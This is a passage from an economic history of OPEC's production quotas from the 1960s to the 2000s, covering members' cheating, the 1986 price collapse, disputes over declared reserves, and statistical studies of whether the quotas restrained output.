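In 1960 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, which sold oil as Esso, predicted that Iran and Iraq would be unreliable partners in any plan to restrict output because they badly needed to produce more, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The results for 1965 do not really test this prediction, because although Iran stayed below its limit, it was OPEC's fastest-growing member after Libya and there is no sign that it turned a buyer away.

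In June 1967, when war between Israel and its neighbours closed the Suez Canal, the Arab exporters in the Middle East reduced their shipments, while Iran and Venezuela increased theirs. Vafai treats this as a breach of "cartel ethics", which is a little unfair, because the Arab reductions were political and not part of OPEC's programme. The episode shows how easily other producers, including Texas, could fill a gap. In July the Railroad Commission of Texas raised the state's total allowable to a record 3,166,000 barrels a day, according to its *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*.

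By then the programme was near its end. OPEC had set targets for a second year, with a total increase of 1.29 million barrels a day, slightly more than in the first. In November 1966, more than a year after the start, OPEC's Economic Commission was still reporting on its efforts to define a joint programme. *OPEC Chronology*, an undated timeline, puts the programme's end in 1967.

### The Caracas plan of 1970

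OPEC returned to the idea in June 1970, when it asked its Economic Commission to study a production plan for 1971 to 1975. In Caracas that December, ministers ordered a committee of senior officials to work out a "definite and realistic" Joint Production Programme to begin in 1972.

The prospects looked better than in 1965. Libya had cut its companies' output that summer and won a higher price. Days before the Caracas meeting, the American embassy in Tripoli warned Washington that producers were now much more likely to cooperate on supply. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970), the Libyan cuts and the closure of a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean had removed about a million barrels a day from a market already short of tankers. A senior Libyan official told the embassy that his country, the only member to exceed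 its limit five years earlier, would support restricting supply through OPEC.

But ministers again found a quicker way to raise their governments' income. In Caracas they also demanded that the companies pay a tax of at least 55 percent on their profits. In February 1971 the companies accepted that rate in the Persian Gulf and added 33 cents a barrel to posted prices. In exchange, the Gulf governments promised not to seek more than the agreed increases for five years. Vafai asked whether this deal undercut the production programme, since the programme's main purpose had been to raise the price.

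In July 1971 the committee reported that a joint programme was too complex. It proposed that all members reduce output whenever the price stayed below an acceptable level for a sustained period, and the conference passed a resolution to that effect. This simpler rule did not require the yearly forecast of demand or the detailed table of permitted growth, but members would still have had to agree on what price was too low and how much each would cut.

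### Texas opens its wells and governments take over theirs

On 16 March 1972 the Texas commission set the allowable at 100 percent for the following month. It held back the East Texas field, where the commission's troubles had begun in 1930, pending a separate decision. Elsewhere in Texas, it stopped limiting wells' output to match demand. The allowable did not fall below 100 percent again until November 1976, when the commission cut it by 1 percent, or 7,500 barrels a day. The commission's chairman presented the cut as a message to the federal government about saving energy and encouraging drilling.

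OPEC's governments were meanwhile taking control of their own oil. Iraq nationalised the Iraq Petroleum Company in June 1972, after a dispute over land the company held but had not developed. The other members backed Iraq. That October, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours were negotiating for part-ownership of their concessions, and ministers were already discussing how governments could sell their share of the oil without flooding the market. By September 1975 they were discussing Venezuela's nationalisation of its oil industry.

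These changes removed one cause of the 1965 failure, because a government that owned its oil company could decide how much the company produced. They also ended the majors' private system of balancing supply among countries. The majors had quarrelled with OPEC, but they had also wanted to keep surplus oil off the market, and governments would now have to do that themselves.

For some years OPEC's members hardly needed to allocate production. In late 1973 OPEC raised its price to about $5 a barrel and then to $11.65, according to The Conversation's *Saudi Arabia is allying with Russia to shore up oil prices*. Members then sold what buyers would take at that price, and some produced less when demand weakened. A CIA assessment written after the price rise named Kuwait, Venezuela, Libya, Iran and Abu Dhabi among those that had cut output, and noted that OPEC as a group had never had to allocate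 production. Saudi Arabia kept its own ceiling of 8.5 million barrels a day, which it lifted in December 1976 and restored the following July.

At such prices a country could afford to sell less. Two million barrels a day at $1.80 bring in $3.6 million, while one million at $11.65 bring in $11.65 million. A high price also makes every extra barrel more tempting to sell, so it does not make producers more disciplined. The arrangement held because buyers still wanted most of the oil that members wanted to sell. In 1979 the revolution in Iran reduced supply and pushed the price up further.

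By 1981 oil cost about $34 a barrel, and a worldwide recession had helped create a glut, according to Time's *OPEC's failure to agree on quotas could bring it down*. Members could no longer sell all they wanted at the official price. In 1982 they adopted their first binding quotas, and this time some of them would have to cut production.

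## OPEC's formal quotas, 1982 to 1999

By March 1982 Saudi light crude, officially still $34 a barrel, sold for only $28 to $29 on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes for prompt delivery. Britain and Norway had cut the price of their North Sea oil by more than $5, and Iran was selling $4 below the OPEC benchmark. In *The Oil Market* (1982), the CIA estimated that companies had 300 to 500 million barrels more in storage than they needed and were using up this oil before buying more.

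Several ministers privately worked out a limit of 18.5 million barrels a day before an emergency meeting in Vienna that month. The full conference agreed on 18 million, including 7.5 million for Saudi Arabia. The Saudis then announced a further cut of 500,000, which they kept outside the agreement because they held that each government alone decided how much it produced. This lowered the ceiling to 17.5 million, about 1.6 million below recent output.

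OPEC set its ceiling by forecasting world demand and subtracting what other producers would supply, then divided the result among its members, according to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992). The CIA's figures show roughly how this worked in 1982. Non-Communist countries would use about 45 million barrels a day, and producers outside OPEC would supply 22.5 million. About 1 million of the remainder would be natural gas liquids, which the quotas did not cover. If companies took 3 to 4 million barrels a day out of storage, OPEC could sell only 17.5 to 18.5 million barrels of crude a day.

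A small forecasting error could therefore require a much larger change in quotas. If demand fell 1 percent below the forecast, OPEC had to cut output by 2.6 percent to keep the price steady. Forecasts of the time were off by much more than 1 percent. The CIA expected demand for OPEC's oil, including gas liquids, to reach 23 to 24 million barrels a day in 1984. OPEC's crude output that year averaged 16.3 million by its own count, according to *OPEC Says Output Was 16.3mn b/d in 1984* in the Middle East Economic Survey (MEES), a trade weekly. Members had set the Vienna ceiling for only three months, but demand did not recover, and they had to keep limiting output for years.

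Iran was at war with Iraq and wanted to sell more oil than its quota of 1.2 million barrels a day allowed. Time reported that some members were soon producing twice their quotas. In December 1982 ministers approved a ceiling of 18.5 million barrels a day for 1983 but could not agree on how to share it.

### The London agreement

In February 1983 Norway and the British state oil trader cut their prices again. Nigeria, whose crude competed directly with North Sea oil, said it would match them. OPEC's ministers then negotiated in London for twelve days and lowered the benchmark price for the first time, from $34 to $29 a barrel, according to Kohl and Rendall in *OPEC and the World Oil Market*.

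They also restored the ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day and agreed on shares. Iran's quota doubled to 2.4 million. Venezuela received 1.675 million, Nigeria and Indonesia 1.3 million each, and Iraq 1.2 million. Saudi Arabia had no quota. It became the swing producer and would vary its output to balance the market. If demand matched the ceiling and everyone else kept to their quotas, it would produce 5 million.

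As swing producer, Saudi Arabia had to adjust its output to offset other members' cheating as well as changes in demand. A 1 percent fall in consumption, about 450,000 barrels a day, would cut Saudi output by 9 percent if Saudi Arabia absorbed all of it. The best wells in Texas had been in a similar position under the commission's orders, but Saudi Arabia had volunteered for the role and could give it up.

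Within four months, a senior delegate accused Nigeria, Iran and the United Arab Emirates of ignoring their quotas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *OPEC affirms spring pact but argues over violations* (1983). OPEC's total output for 1983 was still about 17 million barrels a day, half a million below the ceiling, because Saudi Arabia produced less to make up for the others.

In October 1984 Norway, Britain and Nigeria cut their prices again, and OPEC lowered its ceiling to 16 million barrels a day. The table compares the quotas with estimates of actual output from the CIA's *OPEC: Narrowing Options in a Softening Oil Market* (1985), in millions of barrels a day. It leaves out Gabon, the smallest producer, but includes Gabon's output in the totals.

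| Country | Quota, March 1983 | Quota, October 1984 | Output, April 1985 | Output, May 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.00 (implied) | 4.35 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Iran | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Venezuela | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Nigeria | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Indonesia | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Iraq | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Libya | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
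| United Arab Emirates | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Kuwait | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Algeria | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Qatar | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ecuador | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All OPEC | 17.5 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15.3 |

Twelve of the thirteen members were producing at or above their quotas, though many of the excesses were small and some were no larger than the rounding in the CIA's figures. OPEC's total fell below the ceiling in May only because Saudi output dropped by almost a million barrels a day in a month. It dropped because customers expected a lower price and were putting off purchases, not because the Saudis chose to cut production.

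### How members cheated

OPEC members had agreed on prices as well as quotas. Because the official price was above the market price, a member that wanted to sell more than its quota usually had to sell below the official price to find buyers. In July 1985, Demott quoted an Indonesian trader in *Twinkle, Twinkle, Fading Star* who said official prices were "there to laugh at", and reported that about 80 percent of the world's oil was selling below OPEC's prices, by as much as $2 a barrel.

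A seller could hide a discount by paying the buyer's freight or giving the buyer longer to pay. At 10 percent annual interest, three extra months of credit on a $28 barrel are worth 70 cents, though the invoice price is still $28. Iran made discounts official policy in April 1985, when its parliament reportedly ordered the national oil company to sell much more and the oil minister authorised price cuts. Output had already been rising since February, helped by a tanker shuttle that let buyers load farther from Iraqi attacks. It reached 2.7 million barrels a day in April, up from 1.8 million in January.

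Barter made the real price of oil harder to see. Exporters exchanged oil for weapons, aircraft and industrial goods, according to Yergin. If a government traded a million barrels, valued at the official $28 each, for aircraft it could have bought for $25 million in cash, it was really selling its oil for $25 a barrel. An outsider would need to know what the aircraft were worth to prove it. Saudi Arabia, which complained most about cheating, paid for ten Boeing 747s with oil in 1984.

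A member could also sell refined products. Under a processing deal, it paid a refiner to turn its crude into petrol and heating oil, then sold the products at market prices. OPEC had official prices only for crude, so the member could accept less than the official price for its oil without formally breaking the price agreement. The crude still counted towards its quota, but outsiders found it harder to trace.

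OPEC's quotas excluded condensate, a very light oil that separates from natural gas when the gas reaches the surface. Condensate resembles the lightest crudes, and producers sometimes blend the two, so a government could evade its quota by reporting some of its crude as condensate.

The simplest method was to report less oil than the country produced. OPEC's statistics put its members' output for 1984 at 16.3 million barrels a day, but MEES's *OPEC's Second-Quarter Crude Production Hits 20-Year Low* (1985) estimates it at 17.2 million. The difference of 900,000 barrels a day was larger than Algeria's entire quota, though different definitions of crude may account for part of it.

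Some arrangements were hard to classify. Saudi Arabia divided an area called the Neutral Zone with Kuwait, and it sold much of its share of the zone's oil to Iraq's customers and gave Iraq the money. OPEC counted this oil as Saudi, so Iraq could earn more than its quota allowed without producing more oil.

### The auditors

The Vienna agreement of 1982 created a monitoring committee of ministers that could make inspections. In December 1984 the committee discussed its own failure to reduce output, according to the summaries of OPEC's minutes at NYU Libraries. That month OPEC set up a stronger body, the Ministerial Executive Council, with five ministers, chaired by the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani. All thirteen governments approved the council, according to Seymour's *OPEC Endorses Watchdog Body to Monitor Price and Production Discipline*.

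The council hired a Dutch accounting firm, Klynveld Kraayenhof, to check production and prices. According to MEES's *OPEC Auditors Ask Lloyds to Track Tankers*, the firm then engaged Lloyd's of London to track tankers, so that it could compare members' declared exports with the ships leaving their ports. Tanker movements give a fair idea of how much crude a country exports, but not of the price or of how much oil the country refines and uses at home.

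OPEC promised the accountants every invoice, account and bill of lading, the document that lists a ship's cargo. But Yergin recounts that they struggled even to enter some countries, and that some members shut them out of key facilities. In July 1985 several members, including Iran, were still refusing to hand over the information the accountants needed.

In June 1985, ministers met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and discussed an auditors' report on exports and production. The CIA thought the report would support Yamani's claim that only Saudi Arabia had made sacrifices. In October the council put off its audit of prices but kept checking volumes. The same OPEC conference approved about $1.1 million in extra funds, according to MEES's *OPEC's MEC Puts Off Price Audit*. Nigeria at times exceeded its quota by more than 300,000 barrels a day, earning it about $8 million a day.

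Better access for auditors would probably not have saved the quotas. The CIA and the trade press could already estimate each country's output from outside, and ministers knew who the main offenders were. The council could not impose fines or seize cargoes, so Nigeria, for example, would have lost nothing if an auditor had confirmed that it was over its quota.

A second attempt supports this view. In December 1987 OPEC brought the Dutch firm back and arranged for its teams to visit all the member countries at the same time, so that no country could adjust its figures after seeing another's. The auditors were to submit monthly reports, according to MEES's *Audit Firm to Visit OPEC Member Countries* (1988). They planned a second round of visits for May 1988, including one to Iran. But by November 1988 OPEC was producing about 22.5 million barrels a day, and members had to promise to cut output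 by 4 million.

### Saudi Arabia stops holding back

Saudi output fell from 10.3 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 2 million in June 1985, the lowest level in twenty years. By then Britain was producing more than Saudi Arabia. Saudi oil income had dropped from $100 billion a year to $37 billion, and the government was cancelling refineries and cutting subsidies on food and petrol. Its readily usable foreign assets had fallen to $95 billion, about a third below their peak three years earlier.

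The CIA estimated that Saudi Arabia could cut production to about 1.5 million barrels a day and still meet its domestic needs, but would then have nothing left to export. By selling less oil, Saudi Arabia was also letting Iran sell more and use the income to fight Iraq. At Taif, Yamani delivered King Fahd's warning that Saudi Arabia would stop supporting the price if others kept breaking the rules.

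Few people seem to have believed it. Demott thought in July that the Saudis were unlikely to sell at market prices because they wanted to hold OPEC together. The CIA did not rule out a Saudi price cut but doubted it would win them much of the market.

At a seminar in Oxford in September 1985, Yamani announced that Saudi Arabia would replace its official price with netback pricing, which sets the price of crude based on what its refined products sell for. Suppose the products from a barrel sell for $28, shipping costs $1 and the contract allows the refiner $2 for costs and profit. The refiner then pays $25 for the crude. If the products later sell for only $18, the refiner pays $15 and still keeps its $2.

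*Saudi Arabia's complex relationship to the oil market* (Haas, 2015) explains why this drove prices down so fast. A refiner normally slows down when the extra petrol and heating oil no longer cover the cost of the crude. With a guaranteed margin, it earned more by processing more oil, however far product prices fell. As refiners produced more, product prices dropped, and the price of crude dropped with them.

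The Saudis wanted to get back to their quota of 4.35 million barrels a day. According to Hartshorn's *Netbacks and the Price Collapse*, they had to add about 2 million barrels a day to their exports from the low point in August 1985, roughly trebling them. They reached their target. Other exporters also abandoned official prices, and in December OPEC set up a committee to study how its members could win back market share.

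The price of oil fell from about $30 a barrel in the winter of 1985 to $10 the following summer, according to Kvadsheim's *OPEC’s fading market power*. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) gives about $12 for the first half of 1986, which after inflation was close to the price before OPEC's first great increase in 1973. By July OPEC was producing more than 19.5 million barrels a day, and almost every member, now including Saudi Arabia, was over its old quota. MEES, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Said to Have Exceeded OPEC Quota*, reported that Saudi Arabia would not be the only country to observe a quota.

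### What flooding the market costs

Flooding the market punishes other producers because it lowers the price they receive, and they have little or no spare capacity to sell more. A member exporting 1.5 million barrels a day earns $39 million a day at $26 a barrel, but only $18 million at $12.

Saudi Arabia could make up for the lower price with volume. Hartshorn's figures imply that it was exporting about 1 million barrels a day in August 1985, which earned $28 million a day at the official price of $28 a barrel. Three million barrels a day at $12 earned $36 million. At that volume, Saudi Arabia earned more than it had in August 1985 unless the price fell below about $9.30, and it came close to that in the summer of 1986. The threat was believable because by mid-1985 Saudi Arabia had little to lose by carrying it out.

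If the other members had kept to their quotas and left Saudi Arabia room to export 3 million barrels a day at $28, it would have earned $84 million a day, $48 million more than in a price war. A price war therefore makes sense for the Saudis only if they expect members to comply better afterwards, or if they have already lost most of their sales to members exceeding their quotas and producers outside OPEC.

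Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, interpret the change similarly. They argue that Saudi Arabia stopped being the swing producer when its profits fell below what it could earn if every member chose its own best output. From then on it appears to have tolerated some cheating and retaliated when there was too much.

The punishment also cost members that had kept their quotas as much per barrel as those that had cheated. Producers outside OPEC were slow to cut output because they had already paid for their wells and platforms, which cost little to run. Their combined output did not begin to fall steadily until 1988, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

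Low prices brought OPEC's members back to negotiations. Haas credits Iran with approaching the Saudis in the summer of 1986 to arrange a cut. In August OPEC temporarily restored the 1984 quotas but let Iraq produce as much as it wanted. King Fahd dismissed Yamani on 29 October after disagreements over oil policy and, reportedly, over Yamani's opposition to several large barter deals. In December OPEC adopted new quotas and a fixed price of $18, but Iraq refused to sign.

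Iraq stayed outside the system until November 1988, when it won a quota of 2.64 million barrels a day, equal to Iran's. Saudi Arabia had raised production again that autumn, and prices had fallen. The other members then agreed to cut total output to 18.5 million barrels a day.

Rafael Sandrea, a petroleum engineer, concludes in Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003) that the quota system "essentially has never worked". But the economist Robert Mabro found in a 1989 study, summarised in MEES's *Publications Received* (1989), that every production programme since 1982 had raised the price for a while. Both can be right, because quotas that members kept for a few months could raise the price, which then gave members more reason to exceed them.

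### Quotas and declared reserves

In October 1986 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait called for a permanent new division of quotas. OPEC's secretariat had drawn up a paper on possible criteria, and members were sending in their own proposals. Sandrea lists eight criteria: reserves, production capacity, past production, domestic consumption, production costs, dependence on oil exports, population and foreign debt.

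Members never agreed on a formula for setting quotas, and each criterion favoured some countries over others. Capacity favoured countries rich enough to build wells and leave them idle. Past production favoured those that had pumped hardest, including those that had exceeded their quotas. A larger quota for countries in debt would have rewarded poor financial management. Reserves favoured the Gulf states, but many governments treated their reserves as a state secret, so nobody could check the figures.

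During the 1980s OPEC's declared reserves rose by 80 percent. Kuwait raised its figure from 67 to 93 billion barrels in 1984, the United Arab Emirates from 33 to 97 billion in 1986, and Saudi Arabia from 170 to 255 billion in 1988. Iran, Iraq and Venezuela also announced large increases. Sandrea believes governments raised their figures to claim a larger share under a future quota system.

The rival explanation is that the old figures were too low. Reserves are the part of the oil underground that producers expect to recover at a profit. If a field holds 200 billion barrels and engineers raise the recoverable share from 30 to 45 percent, reserves grow from 60 to 90 billion without a new discovery. The foreign companies that made the earlier estimates had little reason to prove more oil than they planned to produce. After governments took over the fields in the 1970s, their engineers could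 reassess the reserves using more drilling results and better methods. Venezuela also began to count more of its very heavy oil.

The timing fits the quota explanation better. Half a dozen countries raised their reserve estimates within five years, while they were bargaining over shares, and geological reassessments do not usually coincide like that. Several governments then reported almost the same reserves year after year while pumping billions of barrels. But Kuwait raised its estimate two years before the 1986 talks, and Saudi Arabia two years after them.

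Sandrea adds that OPEC countries declare nearly five times as much oil in reserves as other producers with the same production capacity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that limits its output has less reason to build capacity. Many of the fields probably did hold more oil than the companies had reported, and governments probably chose the size and date of the increase with quotas in mind.

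### Iraq, Kuwait and the quarrel of 1990

By early 1990 some of OPEC's richest members were among those exceeding their quotas the most. Kuwait had long considered its quota far too low and had kept exceeding it even after OPEC raised it. "Everybody who could, did," its oil minister said of overproduction that February. "Everybody who couldn't, complained about it." Kuwait wanted to abolish quotas, while Iraq wanted a higher price, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1990).

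In May, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the Emirates agreed to produce less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Members of OPEC Agree to Keep Output Within Quotas*. The Emirates promised to cut output by 200,000 barrels a day to 1.9 million, still about 800,000 above their quota.

Iraq had come out of its war with Iran heavily in debt, and it exported around 2.7 million barrels a day. President Saddam Hussein complained that every $1 fall in the price of a barrel cost his country $1 billion a year, which is about right for that volume of exports. In July his government formally accused Kuwait and the Emirates of overproducing on purpose to harm Iraq. It also accused Kuwait of taking oil from the Rumaila field, which lies under the border between the two countries. Texas well owners had made similar complaints about neighbours who drew from the same field.

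In late July 1990 OPEC raised its target price to $21 and set a new ceiling. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, the only time a quota dispute has ended with one member occupying another. The dispute was only one of Iraq's motives, as it also had territorial claims and wanted relief from its war debts.

The Gulf War removed Iraq's and Kuwait's exports from the market, and other members produced freely to replace them. When OPEC returned to individual quotas in February 1992, Saudi Arabia was unwilling to be the swing producer again and refused to cut its output below 8 million barrels a day, about three times what it produced in May 1985.

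### Venezuela and the cuts of 1998 and 1999

In September 1993, OPEC raised the quotas of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Qatar to bring shares closer to what each country could produce. Venezuela's rose to about 2.4 million barrels a day, but its state oil company was inviting foreign firms back into the country and planned to expand far beyond that. By early 1998, Venezuela was producing almost 3.4 million barrels a day, about 800,000 more than its quota, which OPEC had just raised again. Venezuela had asked the other countries for restraint in 1960, through Pérez Alfonzo, but it now exceeded its quota by more than any other OPEC member.

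In November 1997 OPEC raised its production ceiling by 10 percent, to 27.5 million barrels a day, partly to bring it into line with what members were already pumping. A financial crisis in Asia was cutting demand at the time, and by the end of 1998 the price of oil had fallen to about $10 a barrel.

In March 1998 Saudi Arabia and Venezuela met in Riyadh with Mexico, which did not belong to OPEC, and the three agreed to reduce output. Other exporters joined them, and by the summer OPEC's members had promised to cut 2.6 million barrels a day. They calculated the cuts from what each country was producing that February. Because Venezuela had been overproducing for years, it gave up about 525,000 barrels a day but still ended with a limit of 2.85 million, which was well above its previous quota and gave it a larger share of OPEC's total.

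The price stayed low until members cut production again. In March 1999 they promised to cut another 1.7 million barrels a day, and Mexico, Norway, Oman and Russia offered smaller reductions. This time members made most of the cuts they had promised, and by December oil was selling for about $25 a barrel.

Several things had changed since the 1980s. At $10 a barrel, every exporter was short of money, and Saudi Arabia had made clear that it would not cut alone. Venezuela's new president, Hugo Chávez, who took office in February 1999, wanted a higher price rather than more output. Asian demand was recovering, so members didn't have to restrain output for long before the price rose. A country producing 3 million barrels a day at $10 earned $30 million a day. If it cut production to 2.8 million barrels and the price rose to $25, it earned $70 million a day.

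## What statistical studies find about quota cheating

OPEC's members made most of the cuts they promised in 1999, but in most earlier years they had produced more than they agreed to. Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the most sceptical study of the quotas' effect, argues that they made little or no difference and that OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those".

Colgan compared the quotas with monthly output estimates from the US Energy Information Administration for 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas in 96 percent of months. Its nine main members produced 10 percent more than their quotas on average, an excess of about 1.8 million barrels a day.

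In *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress* (2007), Dibooglu and AlGudhea found that output exceeded quotas by an average of only 3.4 percent between January 1986 and March 2004. They took output from OPEC's own statistics, which Colgan distrusts because a government that overproduces has a reason to underreport. The choice of years may matter too. Colgan mentions that another economist, Smith, estimated 4 percent, apparently using the same data as Colgan but for a different period.

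| Country | Months above quota, 1982–2009 (Colgan) | Average excess over quota, 1986–2004 (Dibooglu and AlGudhea) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algeria | 100% | 3.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 96% | 17.6% |
| Kuwait | 90% | 3.8% |
| Qatar | 90% | 5.0% |
| Nigeria | 88% | 3.5% |
| Libya | 83% | 2.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | 82% | 4.1% |
| Iraq (to March 1998) | 82% | – |
| Venezuela | 77% | 1.9% |
| Iran | 72% | 1.0% |
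| Indonesia | – | −1.7% |

The averages on the right count involuntary production losses as compliance. Venezuela's includes a month in which it produced 72 percent less than its quota, probably during the oil strike of 2002 and 2003. Kuwait's includes a month at 99 percent below quota, presumably after Iraq invaded. Colgan observes that when members did stay within their quotas, the cause was often a strike or an accident rather than a government decision.

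### Obeying a quota and holding oil back

As in 1965, a country can stay within its limit without holding any oil back. Whether it held any back depends on how much it would have produced without an agreement, which nobody can observe. For example, a country that would have produced 3.0 million barrels a day anyway doesn't have to cut output to meet a limit of 3.0 million or more.

| Quota (million barrels a day) | Actual output | Record against quota | Oil held back because of the quota |
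| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | 3.0 | Within quota | None |
| 2.7 | 2.85 | 5.6% above | 150,000 barrels a day |
| 2.7 | 2.5, after a pipeline explosion | Within quota | Possibly none |

If the country that cheats would otherwise have produced 3 million barrels a day, it is the only one that has certainly held oil back. It promised to cut 300,000 barrels a day and cut 150,000, so its compliance rate, the share of a promised cut that a country actually makes, is 50 percent. That rate depends on the starting point. If declining wells would have reduced the country's output to 2.85 million barrels a day anyway, the quota achieved nothing.

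OPEC's way of setting quotas makes it harder to tell whether they affect output. *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (2018), from a Saudi research centre, finds that quota decisions mainly follow the oil price, world demand, demand forecasts and other producers' output. When demand grows, members want to sell more and OPEC raises their quotas. Output and quotas then rise together, but output might have risen even without quotas.

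### Did output respond to OPEC?

Colgan recognises this difficulty, and most of his paper concerns output rather than compliance. He first looks at countries that joined OPEC, and finds that their output grew on average at almost the same rate in the five years after joining as in the five years before. Ecuador's output did not visibly change when it left in 1992, and Angola's rose after it joined in 2007. Among the countries that have joined or left, Colgan finds only one plausible case of restraint, Gabon, whose output fell after it joined in 1975.

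However, this comparison is weak evidence of whether quotas restrain members. Nine countries had joined the five founders by the time Colgan wrote, but eight of them joined before 1982, and OPEC had no formal quotas until then.

Colgan also tested whether members changed their output when OPEC changed their quotas. For the nine main members together, changes in quotas accounted for less than 2 percent of the monthly variation in output. When the combined quota fell by a million barrels a day, output fell by only about 150,000 in the same month.

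Those numbers may understate compliance because the test measures only members' response within one month. If they carried out every change in full, in equal steps over six or seven months, the first month's response would also be about 150,000 barrels. Members may also adjust output before a meeting because they expect its result. Quota changes could explain little of the variation in output even if members complied, since OPEC leaves quotas unchanged in most months while strikes, storms and maintenance affect output all the time.

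The test that Colgan considers strongest compares depletion rates, the share of its proven reserves that a country pumps in a year, for 42 oil-producing states from 1980 to 2009. In a simple comparison, OPEC members' rates were about four percentage points lower than other countries'. But many members have so much oil per person that their governments can pay their bills without pumping as much as possible, and some are risky places to invest. After Colgan adjusted for these and other differences, including wars and sanctions, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

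The reduction could also be real and large, since the margin of error runs from roughly 2.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher. In 1992 Saudi Arabia defended an output of 8 million barrels a day, which amounted to only about 1.1 percent of its declared reserves a year. Even a half-point reduction would be a deep cut for a country like that. The test does not find restraint, but it is too imprecise to rule out a substantial amount.

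The members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than Colgan's model predicted from factors other than OPEC membership. Colgan answers that even if OPEC caused the whole difference, it removed only 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009, or 2 percent of world supply, which he doubts could have a major effect on the price. He may be right about the long run, but in the short run people can hardly change how much oil they use. If a 10 percent increase in price reduces consumption by only 1 percent, removing 2 percent of supply raises the price by about 20 percent until other producers fill the gap.

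The meaning of the adjustment for reserves is also disputed. Colgan thinks that having a lot of oil leads a country both to join OPEC and to pump slowly, so OPEC itself does nothing to limit production. But an agreement could work mainly by persuading its oil-rich members to pump less. Few countries with so much oil per person are outside OPEC, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

Failing to detect collusion is weak evidence that none exists. Firms in the Swiss canton of Ticino ran a cartel under a written agreement, but *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) reports that standard tests often classified their bids as competitive because the cartel matched the bids so closely to each firm's costs. Those tests examine bids for contracts, so the result does not show that Colgan missed collusion in oil.

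### OPEC as a political club

Colgan argues that governments keep negotiating quotas, even if the quotas have no effect, because OPEC is a political club. Its members benefit from looking powerful, so none of them gains by admitting that the cartel doesn't work. Leaders and their supporters can claim credit at home for high oil prices, as Hugo Chávez's supporters did in Venezuela, and foreign governments give members more attention.

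He tested the second benefit with records of diplomatic representation from 1945 to 2000. On average, an OPEC member hosted diplomats from about nine more countries than a comparable oil producer outside the organisation, a difference similar to that made by having nuclear weapons. Within about two years of Ecuador joining in 1973, eleven countries began sending representatives there and one withdrew. After Ecuador left in 1992, no new country sent a representative and Poland withdrew its own.

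Ecuador also began producing oil on a large scale around 1973, so some of those embassies may have opened because of the oil. Colgan's statistics allow for this, and his overall result holds when he uses the amount of oil a country produces. But a government might value OPEC for the prestige of having more embassies and still cut its output when the price collapses.

### Evidence of restraint

Most studies that find some restraint build on James Griffin's 1985 work. Griffin compared several explanations of how each member set its output, including competition, a market-sharing cartel, and governments that pumped just enough to reach an income target. Using quarterly figures from 1971 to 1983, he found that members' output tended to move together, as it would if they were partly sharing the market.

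Colgan objects that producers' output also moves together when they react to the same events, such as a recession, in which everyone sells less with or without a cartel. Most of Griffin's data also come from before the quotas. Spilimbergo (1995), in *Testing the hypothesis of collusive behavior among OPEC members*, adds that the test was static, though the owner of a finite resource is always choosing between selling it now and later.

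*Testing for the cartel in OPEC* (Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera, 2011) uses a statistical model of the oil market from 1974 to 2004 that allows for switches between collusion and competition. It finds both, and collusion made the price measurably higher in some periods. Overall, though, OPEC did not systematically raise the price above the level of Cournot competition.

In Cournot competition, each producer chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, without any agreement. In the earlier example, ten producers had quotas of 1.0 million barrels a day each, and the price was $80. If each keeps expanding for as long as that raises its own profit, they stop at about 1.55 million barrels a day each, and the price falls to about $25. The price stays well above the $10 it costs to produce a barrel because each producer knows its own sales are large enough to push the price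 down, so it limits them. A price above cost therefore does not prove that a cartel is working.

Lin, who studied the market from 1970 to 2004 with a different model, also found collusion among OPEC producers, except towards the end of that period. Both studies infer collusion from prices and quantities, so their results depend on how well they estimate demand and costs.

In *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction* (2019), Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used data on actual costs at 13,248 oil fields, which accounted for 92 percent of world production, from 1970 to 2014. In a competitive market, the world would extract its cheapest oil first and put off the expense of extracting the rest. To calculate what that would have cost, they assigned each year's actual world production to the cheapest fields available. They limited annual extraction from each field, usually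 to 10 percent of its reserves.

The world spent $2,499 billion on extraction, in 2014 dollars discounted to 1970, and $744 billion of that was avoidable. Asker and colleagues attribute 14.1 to 21.9 percent of the waste, or $105 billion to $163 billion, to market power. Taxes, wars and politics probably account for much of the rest. At the 2014 rate of production, OPEC's reserves would have lasted 19 years and reserves elsewhere only 10, although OPEC's oil was generally cheaper to extract.

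This is the best evidence that some producers left cheap oil in the ground while others pumped expensive oil, but it does not show that quotas were the reason. Asker and colleagues deliberately avoid modelling how OPEC works, and the period they study includes twelve years before formal quotas began. Saudi Arabia could have caused much the same pattern on its own by limiting its output to increase its profit.

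Colgan considers that plausible. In his comparison of depletion rates, Saudi Arabia's was about 1.6 points lower than expected, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Colgan and Asker's team agree that Saudi Arabia pumps slowly, possibly to influence the market, but they differ over how much of this to attribute to OPEC.

### Who cheats, and when

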